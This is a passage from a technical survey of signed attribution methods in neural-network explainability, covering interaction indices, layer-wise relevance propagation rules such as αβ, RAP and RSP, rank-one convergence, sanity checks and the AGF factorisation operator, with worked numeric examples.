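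The labels in the table also depend on where the expansion starts. At the zero baseline, the first-order terms of 2a − ab are +4 and 0, which differ from the values gradient times input gives, and the interaction is −6. Deng and colleagues' proof for that method expands the score at the input instead, where the first-order terms are −2 and −6 and the remaining interaction changes sign to +6.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the theory, makes every expansion at the input and treats occlusion of a single feature as a method without interactions. In the 2023 version, which expands at the baseline, the same method includes every interaction in full. It is therefore safer to say that gradient times input ignores how the gradient changes between baseline and input than that it leaves out interactions.

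### Reporting interactions separately

Second-order attribution avoids part of the problem by giving each pair of features its own number. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from the fact that an attribution from integrated gradients is itself a function of the input. They apply integrated gradients a second time, to that function, and call the result integrated Hessians (a Hessian is a table of second derivatives). For two different features,

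Γ(i,j) = Δᵢ · Δⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · fᵢⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ,

where fᵢⱼ is now the second derivative at the point in brackets. Each feature also has a main effect, Γ(i,i), which is its ordinary attribution minus its interactions with all other features. All the entries together add up to the change in score from the baseline.

In the example 2a − ab, the mixed second derivative is −1 everywhere and the double integral of αβ is ¼. So Γ(a,b) = 2 × 3 × (−1) × ¼ = −1.5, and Γ(b,a) is the same. The main effects are 1 + 1.5 = +2.5 for a and −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 for b. The negative main effect for b is odd, because b has no effect on its own. It arises because Integrated Hessians leaves half of the product ab inside the main effects, so a feature with a negative main effect does not necessarily count against the class by itself.

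Another family of methods extends the Shapley value to pairs. Its building block is the joint effect of i and j when a set T of other features is already present:

D(T) = f(T, i, j) − f(T, i) − f(T, j) + f(T).

The Shapley interaction index averages D(T) over the possible sets. As *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out, its values no longer add up to the score once it includes pairs. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) restores the sum with a different average over random orderings of the features. When the largest sets are pairs, a single feature gets its effect when added alone to the baseline, and a pair gets

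(2/n) · Σ_T D(T) / (n−1 choose |T|),

a formula that *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states for sets of any size. Here n is the number of features and |T| the number in T.

| Method, for f = 2a − ab | a | b | a and b jointly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −2 | −6 | – | −8 |
| Integrated gradients | +1 | −3 | – | −2 |
| Integrated Hessians | +2.5 | −1.5 | −3 | −2 |
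| Shapley interaction index | +1 | −3 | −6 | −8 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | +4 | 0 | −6 | −2 |

Only the Shapley–Taylor index recovers the independent effects and the interaction exactly, and it does so because the example has no interaction larger than a pair. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) compares the index's top-order values to the remainder of a Taylor series, since they absorb all higher-order interactions. In the study room, each of the three pairs would get two thirds, although no pair has a joint effect without the third object.

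Scoring pairs of features separately can explain signs that are puzzling when each feature has only a single attribution. Janizek and colleagues compared two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pretrained transformer predicted a positive review with 98.2 per cent confidence. Its attribution for "bad" was negative, but the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A convolutional network trained from scratch predicted a negative review with 97.6 per cent confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

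The clearest case is XOR (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on and can be written as a + b − 2ab. When both inputs are on, integrated gradients gives each its independent effect of +1 plus half of the −2 interaction, for a total of 0. It also gives each 0 when neither is on. Integrated Hessians distinguishes the two cases because the interaction is negative in the first and zero in the second.

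ReLU networks again need special treatment, since their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, without retraining. The interactions are therefore computed for a slightly different function than the original network.

The number of pairs is a bigger obstacle, because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and therefore about 11 billion pairs. Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on 1,000 samples with up to 500 features, using a five-layer network. Integrated Hessians was slower than the other methods when there were few features and faster when there were many. At 500 features, estimating the Shapley interaction index from only 200 random samples would have taken about 1,000 hours.

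They also compared accuracy on an artificial task with 10 features and 20 known pairwise interactions. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error grew. They report that integrated Hessians beat all the other methods on five types of interaction, but the caption to the only plot in the main text excludes the far slower Shapley estimate from that claim.

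### Tests on tasks with known logic

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) built 21 small datasets from AND, OR and XOR gates. Most inputs feed a gate, but some never affect the answer. A good explanation should therefore rank every input needed for the answer above all the irrelevant ones. They tested 14 attribution methods, four of which can also score pairs of inputs, on small convolutional networks and transformers. The 336 experiments involved 404,880 trained networks, including those retrained on masked data. The main results use only networks that solved their task perfectly.

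No method passed consistently. Integrated gradients did best on average, but in 26 per cent of cases at least one needed input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. The figure was 46 per cent for Grad-CAM and 52 per cent for SHAP-IQ, which estimates Shapley interactions. All methods had trouble with XOR gates. Some of these errors may be due more to the networks than to the methods, because an input that is irrelevant to the logic can still shift a network's score slightly without changing its answer.

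Schwenke and Atzmueller also tested leaving negative scores unchanged, setting them to zero, and taking their absolute values so that a large negative score counted as highly relevant. For each method, they kept the option that ranked the needed inputs best. Integrated gradients worked best with absolute values. DeepLIFT, which divides interactions by the same rule within each layer, worked best with negative scores set to zero. Grad-CAM worked best with its scores unchanged.

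Keeping only the positive part of an integrated gradients map can therefore discard inputs that the answer depends on. In XOR, for example, the second active input makes the answer false. The negative signs can still be correct, because the test measures whether an input matters, not in which direction.

The study offers less evidence for second-order attribution than its title might suggest. To rank single inputs, Schwenke and Atzmueller reduced each table of pair scores to one number per input by taking the largest value in each row. In another test, they averaged the scores for each input value, or for each pair of values, and used the averages to predict the network's answers. Pairs did better than single values for all 14 methods, with Grad-CAM, for instance, rising from 67 to 75 per cent.

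But Grad-CAM does not score pairs. Schwenke and Atzmueller created pair scores by copying its single scores into a square table, so the improvement came from recording which values occur together. SHAP-IQ, which does measure interactions, reached only 61 per cent with pairs.

They expect XOR to be rare in photographs, where a dog in the picture does not rule out a cat. They think feature interactions in photographs are more like combinations of AND and OR, on which integrated gradients ranked best. That may hold for detecting whether an object is present, but it is less convincing for telling similar classes apart, where one feature can change what another indicates, as the muzzle changes what the ear indicates.

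*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) tested eight maps on 8-by-8 images that contain a four-pixel shape. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is a matrix of gradient products, averaged over the training images. Its diagonal holds the average squared gradient at each pixel, which Katakam uses as a single map for all images. The first four rows below give measures of the overlap between a map and the true shape. The last row gives the share of images in which the map's highest pixel lies on the shape.

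| Task | Random | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | AGOP diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.059 | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.113 | 0.235 |
| Multiplicative | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.337 |
| Moving shape | 0.061 | 0.225 | 0.540 | 0.098 | 0.080 |
| XOR | −0.008 | −0.038 | −0.142 | −0.017 | −0.062 |
| XOR, highest pixel | 0.048 | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.000 | 0.497 |

In the multiplicative task, the shape multiplies the random background instead of adding to it, and integrated gradients scores below random. In the XOR task, no method's overlap exceeds 0.01. But ordinary overlap cannot be negative, so these figures must be on a different scale from the rest.

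The failure on XOR is also only partial. The pixel with the highest value on the AGOP diagonal lies on the shape in about half the images, ten times as often as by chance. The formula a + b − 2ab suggests why. The gradient for a is 1 − 2b, which is +1 when b is off and −1 when b is on. Its average over both cases is zero, but the average of its square is 1. Squaring preserves the information that a matters and discards the sign, which depends entirely on b. The map works only because the shape stays in one place, and it does poorly when the shape moves.

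Katakam concludes that XOR requires second-order methods, but did not test any, and left out the off-diagonal part of the AGOP table, which might capture joint effects. All the maps compared are non-negative, so the benchmark shows where the methods assign importance but cannot test the signs of the attributions.

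## Passing positive and negative relevance backward through the layers

A relevance method passes the class score backward through a network, and its rule for splitting relevance can treat supporting contributions differently from opposing ones at every layer. The sign of the final map depends on how the rule treats them.

### The plain rule and conservation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They define it by constraints instead of a single formula. The main constraint is the conservation rule, which they apply to each unit as well as to each layer. They also want positive relevance to indicate evidence for the class and negative relevance to indicate evidence against it.

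Conserving total relevance between layers does not guarantee that the signs show which units count for or against the prediction. Suppose a unit with relevance 2 received contributions of +6 from one unit and −4 from another. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the contributions' absolute values gives 1.2 and 0.8. These add up to 2, but a rule like this never lets a unit count against the prediction. Bach and colleagues use a similar rule as a counterexample and call its signs unrealistic for many classification problems.

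Their more plausible rule keeps the signs. Let z(i,j) be the contribution of lower unit i to upper unit j, that is, its activation times the connecting weight. Then

R(i) = Σⱼ [z(i,j) / Σₖ z(k,j)] · R(j).

In the example, the upper unit has relevance +2, and the lower units receive 6/2 and −4/2 of it, which gives +6 and −4. If the upper unit had relevance −2, they would receive −6 and +4. The second unit would then get positive relevance because it contributes negatively to a unit that counts against the class, which is the correct result if the sign shows whether a unit counts for or against the class.

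The plain rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, if the contributions are +6 and −5.9 and the relevance is 2, the shares are +120 and −118. The ε version adds a small constant to the denominator. A constant of 0.1 halves the shares to +60 and −59, but they then sum to 1, so half the relevance is lost. In ReLU networks, the plain rule amounts to gradient times input, so its maps have the same speckled signs.

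### Separate treatment for each sign

The αβ rule avoids near-cancellation by dividing relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

R(i) = Σⱼ [α · z(i,j)⁺ / Σₖ z(k,j)⁺ − β · z(i,j)⁻ / Σₖ z(k,j)⁻] · R(j).

The user chooses α and β so that α − β = 1, which preserves total relevance as long as a unit has both positive and negative contributions. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule is called z⁺, and only positive contributions receive relevance. The table applies these rules to the example. Its last row shows Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP), the method by Nam and colleagues that uses sign to indicate relative importance.

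| Rule | Unit contributing +6 | Unit contributing −4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +6 | −4 | 2 |
| αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | +4 | −2 | 2 |
| z⁺ | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| RAP | +1.6 | +0.4 | 2 |

The αβ rule preserves the sign of each contribution but not its size. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs with positive contributions together always receive twice the unit's relevance, and those with negative contributions together receive −1 times it. For contributions of +6 and −1 and a relevance of 5, the shares are +10 and −5, even though the negative contribution reduced the sum by only 1.

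The z⁺ rule produces no negative relevance when the class score is positive. Deep Taylor decomposition, which derives relevance rules from Taylor expansions of single units, uses z⁺ wherever the activations come from a ReLU. Pixel values can be negative, so many methods use another rule, zᴮ, for the last step to the image. It replaces each contribution x·w with x·w − l·w⁺ − h·w⁻, where l and h are the lowest and highest possible pixel values. This expression is never negative either, so the sign of a pixel's relevance comes entirely from the layers above.

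Deng and colleagues describe RevealCancel, the sign-splitting variant of DeepLIFT, as considering the overall marginal effects of the positive and negative terms separately. Each group's effect depends on whether it is added first or second, so RevealCancel averages over both orders. If the example unit is a ReLU with a baseline of zero, adding +6 first raises its output from 0 to 6, but adding it after −4 raises the output only from 0 to 2. Adding −4 first changes nothing, and adding it after +6 lowers the output by 4. The average effects are therefore +4 for the positive group and −2 for the negative group.

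These averages equal the αβ shares only because of the numbers in this example. With contributions of +6 and −5, the averages are +3.5 and −2.5, but the αβ rule would divide the output of 1 into +2 and −1.

### Contrasting one class with the others

LRP maps often look the same whichever class they explain. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied the z⁺ rule to three standard ImageNet classifiers, with zᴮ at the first layer. For each photograph they drew one map for each of the top three classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical and highlighted the same foreground objects.

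Gu and colleagues' remedy, contrastive LRP (CLRP), computes one relevance map for the chosen class and another for its opposite, such as "zebra" and "non-zebra". It subtracts the second map from the first and sets negative differences to zero. They build the opposite map in two ways. One spreads the zebra score evenly over all other classes and passes it back through the layers. The other starts from the zebra unit but reverses the sign of all its incoming weights.

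Both maps start with the same total relevance, so if relevance is conserved, their difference sums to zero before the negative values are dropped. A positive value means that a pixel matters more for "zebra" than for "non-zebra". A zero can mean that the pixel is irrelevant, matters equally for both, or favours the other classes.

Spreading the score evenly treats close and distant rival classes alike. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) criticises this using the example of a small network in which the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of a useful hidden unit, so the map highlights the wrong input. Its alternative, SGLRP, starts from the gradient of the chosen class's probability. If that probability is p and a rival's is q, the gradient is p(1 − p) with respect to the chosen class's score and −pq with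 respect to the rival's.

Suppose the network gives "husky" a probability of 0.6, "wolf" 0.3 and "fox" 0.1, and the husky score is 5. CLRP starts with +5 for the husky and −2.5 for each of the others. The softmax gradient is +0.24 for the husky, −0.18 for the wolf and −0.06 for the fox, so the wolf gets three times the weight of the fox. Wang and Wang's contrastive version of Grad-CAM also gives the most weight to the most probable alternatives.

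### Relative Attributing Propagation

A problem with the αβ rule motivated RAP. A strongly active unit usually feeds many units above it, some through positive weights and some through negative ones. Suppose such a unit supplies 90 per cent of the positive input to unit A, which has relevance 1, and 90 per cent of the negative input to unit B, which has relevance 2. With α = 2 and β = 1, it receives +1.8 from A and −1.8 from B. Its total relevance is zero, even though it strongly influences both.

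Nam and colleagues show the same effect on a photograph of a dog. When they passed positive and negative relevance backward through VGG-16 separately, each collected on the dog. Combining the two cancelled most of the values and left positive and negative spots scattered side by side, wherever one slightly exceeded the other.

RAP avoids this by adding the two influences instead of subtracting them. At the last layer, it takes the absolute value of each unit's contribution and scales these values so that they add up to the class score. Apart from an adjustment for the bias, this is the division that Bach and colleagues gave as a counterexample. They rejected it because it discards the direction of each contribution, which is the reason RAP uses it.

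In each convolutional layer below, RAP then works in three steps. For the unit with relevance 2 and contributions of +6 and −4, they are:

1. Divide the full relevance among the positive contributions. The +6 unit gets 2.
2. Give the negative contributions an extra amount, equal to the relevance times their share of all contributions by size. That share is 4/10, so the −4 unit gets 0.8. The total is now 2.8.
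3. Subtract the excess of 0.8 evenly from all active units. Each loses 0.4, which leaves 1.6 and 0.4 and restores the total of 2.

Both values are positive, although one unit raised the sum and the other lowered it. In RAP, negative values appear when a contribution is small, even if it raised the sum. Suppose the +6 came from two units, one contributing +5.5 and the other +0.5. The first two steps give them 1.83 and 0.17, and the −4 unit still gets 0.8. Each of the three then loses 0.27, which leaves about +1.57 for the +5.5 unit, −0.10 for the +0.5 unit and +0.53 for the −4 unit.

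The sign in RAP therefore indicates relative importance, not whether a unit raises or lowers the class score. Nam and colleagues intend this, and describe negative relevance as "a relatively lower priority for the prediction result". A blue patch on a RAP map is no reason to expect that covering it would raise the class score. The dividing line between positive and negative also depends on the amount of negative contribution to redistribute and the number of active units, so values just below and just above zero differ little.

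The original tests measured how well the signs matched objects. The outside–inside ratio compares misplaced relevance with correctly placed relevance. Relevance is misplaced if it is positive outside the object's bounding box or negative inside it. A lower ratio is better, and signs unrelated to the box would score about 1. The results below are for VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs and also include pixel accuracy.

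| Method | Outside–inside ratio | Pixel accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | 0.252 | 79.2 |
| αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | 0.616 | 73.0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.989 | 66.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.230 | 66.5 |

The z⁺ rule produces no negative values, but its pixel accuracy was 75.4 per cent. RAP's lead was large at the time. The accuracy test used zero as the cutoff between object and background for every method that produces both positive and negative values, which suits a method designed to make the background negative. In gradient times input and integrated gradients, a negative value on part of the object may correctly show that the part lowers the score.

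The removal test has a similar bias. Nam and colleagues set the 4,000 lowest-ranked pixels to zero in steps of 100. Accuracy hardly changed for RAP but fell quickly for other methods that produce negative values. This confirms that RAP's negative pixels are unimportant but does not show that the other methods assigned the wrong sign, because their most negative pixels often lie on the object.

### Adding rivals to the ranking

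RAP separates objects from background, but Nam, Choi and Lee (2020) acknowledge in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation* that its maps do not distinguish between the predicted classes. Their successor to RAP, Relative Sectional Propagation (RSP), reserves strongly negative values for competing classes, which they call hostile. In a picture of a person holding a bottle, "person" is a hostile class when the target is "bottle".

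RSP starts at the last convolutional layer with maps like Grad-CAM's, but keeps the channels separate. For n rivals, it multiplies the target's map by n and subtracts the rivals' maps. It then removes any unit whose sign differs from that of the total across channels at its position. If two channels at one position have the values +3 and −5, the total is −2, so RSP removes the +3. Without this purging, strongly active units would receive both positive and negative relevance during the backward pass, and the two would cancel much as they do under the αβ rule.

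The method next scales the map so that its positive values add up to twice the size of its negative ones, and passes both parts down in proportion to each unit's influence. At each layer, it doubles all values and subtracts the original total evenly from the active units, which preserves the total and makes values near zero negative. A negative value can therefore mean that a location supports a rival class or that it hardly matters, and only the value's size helps distinguish the two. Users can also treat every other class as a rival, instead of only the predicted ones. This located objects better on ResNet-50 but mostly did worse on VGG-16.

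Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, conclude that conserving the class score does little to make a relevance map reflect the strength of the evidence. Relevance rules divide the score proportionally, so doubling it doubles every value without changing the pattern, and making it negative reverses every sign.

Their method, renamed Attribution Equilibrium in the later *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation With Attribution Equilibrium*, gives the user a setting γ between 1 and 2 for the amount of positive evidence. In the 2022 version, the starting map is activation times pooled gradient, with both signs kept. At each layer, the method scales the positive part to a total of γ and the negative part to −1, then combines four terms:

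- Both parts go to the units below in proportion to activation times the size of the weight, ignoring the weight's sign.
- Active units get further positive relevance, however strongly or weakly they respond.
- Inactive units get negative relevance, because they passed nothing on.
- Active units all lose the same amount, as in RAP.

The four terms add up to γ − 2. Nam and Lee use γ = 1 for their pictures, so the total is −1 and most of the map is negative. With VGG-16, only about 12 per cent of pixels in a set of everyday photographs were positive.

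Most of the improvement came from the even subtraction, which moves the zero point, rather than from the new ways of assigning positive and negative relevance. Nam and Lee measured how often the pixel with the highest relevance fell on the right object, with γ set to 2. For VGG-16, the first term alone scored 83.9 per cent, and adding the subtraction raised this to 87.2. Adding the terms for active and inactive units did not change this score, but it raised the score on difficult images from 73.2 to 74.8.

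### Why positive-only relevance loses the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) raise the main objection to sign-splitting rules in *When Explanations Lie*. They prove that, under mild conditions, the relevance map produced by the z⁺ rule depends less on the later layers, which decide the class, as a network gets deeper.

The z⁺ rule turns each layer into a table of shares, or matrix, with no negative entries. Take two upper units and two lower ones. The first upper unit passes 70 per cent of its relevance to lower unit 1 and 30 per cent to lower unit 2. The second passes 40 and 60 per cent:

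| | From upper unit 1 | From upper unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To lower unit 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To lower unit 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose all the relevance for "cat" is on upper unit 1 and all the relevance for "dog" is on upper unit 2. For simplicity, assume every layer has the same shares. The relevance then spreads as follows.

| Layers passed | Cat: units 1 and 2 (%) | Dog: units 1 and 2 (%) | Gap at unit 1 |
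|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0, 30.0 | 40.0, 60.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 61.0, 39.0 | 52.0, 48.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 58.3, 41.7 | 55.6, 44.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 57.2, 42.8 | 57.0, 43.0 | 0.2 |

Each layer shrinks the gap between the explanations for "cat" and "dog" to 30 per cent of its previous size. The explanations start with nothing in common, but after five layers they are practically the same.

The general proof uses the same idea. Each column of the matrix nearest the image can be drawn as an arrow. All entries are non-negative, so the arrows point into the same quadrant and span a cone. Whatever relevance arrives from above, the result is a mixture of these arrows with non-negative weights, so it stays inside the cone. Each further matrix narrows the cone, until only one direction remains. A matrix whose columns all point in one direction has rank one, so multiplying it by any starting relevance gives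 the same pattern, except that its strength may differ or every sign may be reversed.

The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to converge to a limit. The limit cannot have a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns, because upper units that feed entirely separate parts of the layer below never mix. Convolutional layers partly resemble this case, since their units connect only to nearby positions. Sixt and colleagues therefore expect the units at each position to converge first, and convergence across the whole image to take longer.

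Negative entries remove the guarantee. For example, mixing the arrows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) with weights of 2 and −1 gives (1, 0), which lies outside the cone. In practice, though, a few negative entries are not enough to prevent convergence. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still converged in the experiments. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but still converged considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisier.

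Sixt and colleagues ran three experiments on 200 images, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. They first compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random one. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the converging methods scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. They then replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer. The converging methods produced similar maps even after some convolutional layers were random.

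The third experiment kept the weights unchanged and fed two random sets of relevance values into an upper layer. If a rule preserves information from the upper layers, the two results should differ. For every method except the plain rule and DeepLIFT, the results pointed in almost the same direction in the lower layers, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. For the z⁺ rule, the similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the small network.

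Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of an entire z⁺ map without changing its pattern. The theorem predicts this when the new class score is negative. In that case, red and blue reflect the sign of the score and don't show which parts of the picture support the class.

DeepLIFT is the exception among the modified rules, because its positive and negative relevance can influence each other as they pass through positive and negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues kept the two apart, DeepLIFT converged as well. The plain rule also avoids the problem, but they count it as a gradient method because it matches gradient times input. The problem therefore arises when relevance of one sign never mixes with relevance of the other, not simply from separating the signs. This also bears on SplitLRP, which keeps separate streams.

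The finding also changes the explanation for Gu and colleagues' nearly identical maps. They had attributed the similarity to the pattern of active ReLUs and pooling switches, which is the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject this account because ordinary gradients pass through the same switches and do not converge.

Contrastive LRP subtracts two maps that are already nearly alike, so it does not remove the convergence. In the two-by-two example, the difference between cat and dog after five layers is +0.2 at unit 1 and −0.2 at unit 2. Scaling up this difference can make the classes look distinct, but the details still have to come from the few directions that remain. Another common remedy uses the plain rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the upper layers could then change the brightness of whole regions but not which details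 were highlighted.

Sixt and colleagues did not test RAP, and their theorem does not apply to it directly because RAP's even subtraction can create negative entries. But all entries are non-negative before the subtraction, and RAP's developers found that its maps did not distinguish classes, so RAP seems to share at least part of the weakness.

### Sanity checks and negative filtering

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the test with random weights in 2018 as a sanity check. They argued that if randomising a network changes its predictions but not its explanations, the explanations cannot depend much on what the network has learned. They pointed out that even an edge detector, which does not use the network at all, can produce something that looks like a saliency map. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed the test, as did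 Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the maps of both methods identical in the early layers, but guided backpropagation still failed in their own tests.

RSP and Gradient Hedging appear to pass the randomisation test. The papers introducing them include example maps that change greatly as VGG-16 is randomised from the top, but no measurements of the change. Both methods also take their starting map from gradients through the upper layers, so that map will change when those layers do, whatever happens to the relevance further down.

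Critics have disputed what the check measures. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) describes replies which found that the outcome depends on the network's task and on how researchers process the maps before comparing them. Another reply, by Binder and colleagues, found that methods can rank well on removal tests and badly on randomisation tests. They explain this by arguing that random upper layers tend to preserve the scale of activations, so strongly active units still dominate the map. On this view, a map that changes little after randomisation is not necessarily unfaithful.

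Zheng and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call negative filtering. Guided backpropagation, the z⁺ rule and several related methods all drop backward-pass terms that would make the result less like the layer's activations, which at the bottom layer are the image itself.

A small example shows why the result resembles the input. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and two ReLU units have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both units are active, since each receives 1. If the layers above send back +1 for the first unit and −1 for the second, the gradient at the input is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which is at right angles to the input. Dropping the negative signal leaves (1, 1), which is 45° from the input. A ReLU unit is active only when its weight vector is less than 90° from the input, so adding the weights of active units, without subtracting any, gives a vector that also leans towards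 the input.

Zheng and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer and enough random weights spread evenly in all directions, the filtered map approximates the image. They also argue that the effect builds up over several layers. On VGG-16, the map resembled the image more closely as they applied the filtering rules to more layers, and more closely with random weights than with trained ones. Randomising the upper layers does not disturb this process, which would explain the failed sanity checks.

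They also tested the competing accounts. To test the one from Binder and colleagues, they passed back signals from only the strongest 10 per cent of active units in a layer, and then from only the weakest 10 per cent. In the higher layers, both gave nearly the same map, so large activations do not seem to be essential.

To challenge the rank-one account, they removed most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence that the maps respond to some changes in the upper layers. But the rank-one theorem excludes some very sparse matrices, and Sixt and colleagues allow for upper layers that brighten or dim whole regions. Removing nearly all connections could stop relevance from reaching parts of the image without contradicting either point. Negative filtering does cover more methods than the rank-one account,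 since guided backpropagation can fail the check even though the matrices it multiplies are not all non-negative.

The account also suggests that if a guided backpropagation map resembles the input, a negative value may only mark a pixel whose value is below zero after preprocessing, such as a dark patch. Zheng and colleagues treat negative scores as part of the information the network uses, not as evidence against the class. They tested such maps by rescaling them to the range of ordinary images and feeding them back into a network trained on CIFAR-10. When the network responded to the map much as it had to the photograph, its original prediction was more likely to be correct. This link was weak when they instead inserted only the highest-scoring pixels into a blank image. That procedure discards negative values but also creates an unnatural picture, so the comparison cannot isolate the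 effect of the sign.

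## The factorisation step in attribution guided factorisation

AGF uses a signed relevance map to guide a further calculation, whereas RAP uses the map itself as the explanation. At each convolutional layer, AGF uses the map's sign to divide the image roughly into object and background, then recalculates that division using the layer's own activations and gradients.

### Saliency bias

Gur and colleagues wanted a method that could explain more than the network's top prediction. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the network predicts "dog", and a user asks which parts of the image support "cat". Many methods return a map that still highlights the dog. Gur and colleagues call this tendency to highlight strongly activated regions the saliency bias.

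Activation–gradient products can highlight the wrong object when its activations are large. Suppose an image contains a dog and a cat. A unit on the dog has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.1 for "cat", while a unit on the cat has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.8. The gradient is eight times larger on the cat, but the product is 1.0 on the dog and 0.8 on the cat, so the dog appears to be the stronger evidence for "cat".

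Gur and colleagues also blame this bias for explanations that fail the sanity check with random weights. That seems too broad, and saliency bias is probably one of several causes. Sixt and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both explain those failures without appealing to strong activations, and Grad-CAM can distinguish two objects even though it also multiplies by activations.

### The operator step by step

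The factorisation operator takes two inputs. One is a layer's activations or gradients. The other is a partition map with one number per position, which AGF derives from the relevance of the layer above. The operator then works as follows:

1. Divide the layer's values by their maximum and flatten them into a table with one row per channel and one column per position. A layer with 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid gives a table of 512 by 196.
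2. Apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), to every entry a. The result is H, whose entries all lie between 0 and 1.
3. Average the columns of H where the partition map is positive. This gives the foreground pattern R_f, with one number per channel. The average of the remaining columns is the background pattern R_b.
4. For each position, find the two weights W_f and W_b that bring W_f · R_f + W_b · R_b as close as possible to that position's column of H, in the least-squares sense.
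5. Replace negative weights with zero.
6. Output W_f − W_b.

If R is the table with R_b and R_f as its two columns, steps 4 and 5 are

W = ((RᵀR)⁻¹ Rᵀ H)⁺.

The only matrix to invert, RᵀR, is two by two, so the calculation is cheap however many channels the layer has.

AGF runs the operator twice at each convolutional layer, once on the activations and once on the gradients, and keeps only the positive part of each output. It skips the operator in fully connected layers.

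### An example with five positions

In an example layer with two channels and five positions, the partition map marks only the first two positions as foreground, although the fifth has the same activations.

| Position | Normalised activations | Partition map | W_f before clipping | W_b before clipping | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | Foreground | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | Foreground | 1 | 0 | 1 |
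| 3 | (0, 1) | Background | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | Background | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | Background | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sigmoid turns 1 into 0.731 and 0 into 0.5. The foreground pattern is therefore (0.731, 0.5). The background pattern is the average of positions 3, 4 and 5, which is (0.577, 0.654).

Positions 1, 2 and 5 match the foreground pattern exactly, so they get a foreground weight of 1 and a background weight of 0. Positions 3 and 4 have the column (0.5, 0.731), which equals 1.5 times the background pattern minus 0.5 times the foreground pattern. Clipping sets the −0.5 to 0, which leaves an output of −1.5. AGF then sets negative outputs to 0, so the final outputs at the five positions are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1.

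### Why this is more than masking

The operator recovers position 5, which a mask would delete along with everything else except the activations at positions 1 and 2. It can do this because the partition map affects the output only through the two averages, so two positions with the same activations always get the same output, even if the map puts them on opposite sides. For the same reason, the operator can move a wrongly marked position out of the foreground.

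The map can in fact be quite poor. Suppose a layer has only two kinds of position, A on the object and B elsewhere. Let p be the share of A among the positions marked as foreground, and q its share among those marked as background. If p is greater than q, solving the equations gives

- (1 − q)/(p − q) at every A position, and
- −p/(p − q) at every B position.

In the example, p is 1 and q is one third, which gives 1 and −1.5. The signs are all right when p is greater than q, meaning the object's pattern is more common in the marked foreground than in the marked background, and all wrong when p is less than q. So if the user asks about the cat but the partition map covers the dog, the dog's pattern gets a positive sign throughout the layer.

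A positive output means that fitting the position's values across the channels takes more of the foreground pattern than of the background pattern. It does not mean that the position raises the class score, even when the operator is applied to gradients. For example, if the normalised gradients are (−1, 0) at a foreground position and (1, 0) at a background position, the operator outputs +1 for the foreground position and −1 for the background position. But increasing the first channel's activation at the foreground position would lower the class score.

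### Origins in texture segmentation

The operator comes from work on dividing images into regions of different texture. *Image segmentation using local spectral histograms and linear regression* (Yuan, Wang and Li, 2012) describes each pixel by histograms of several filter responses in a window around it. A window that straddles two regions is hard to classify because its histograms resemble those of neither region. But they are a mixture of the two, weighted by how much of the window each region covers. If the window is 70 per cent grass and 30 per cent water, its histogram is 0.7 times the histogram of the grassy part plus 0.3 times that of the watery part.

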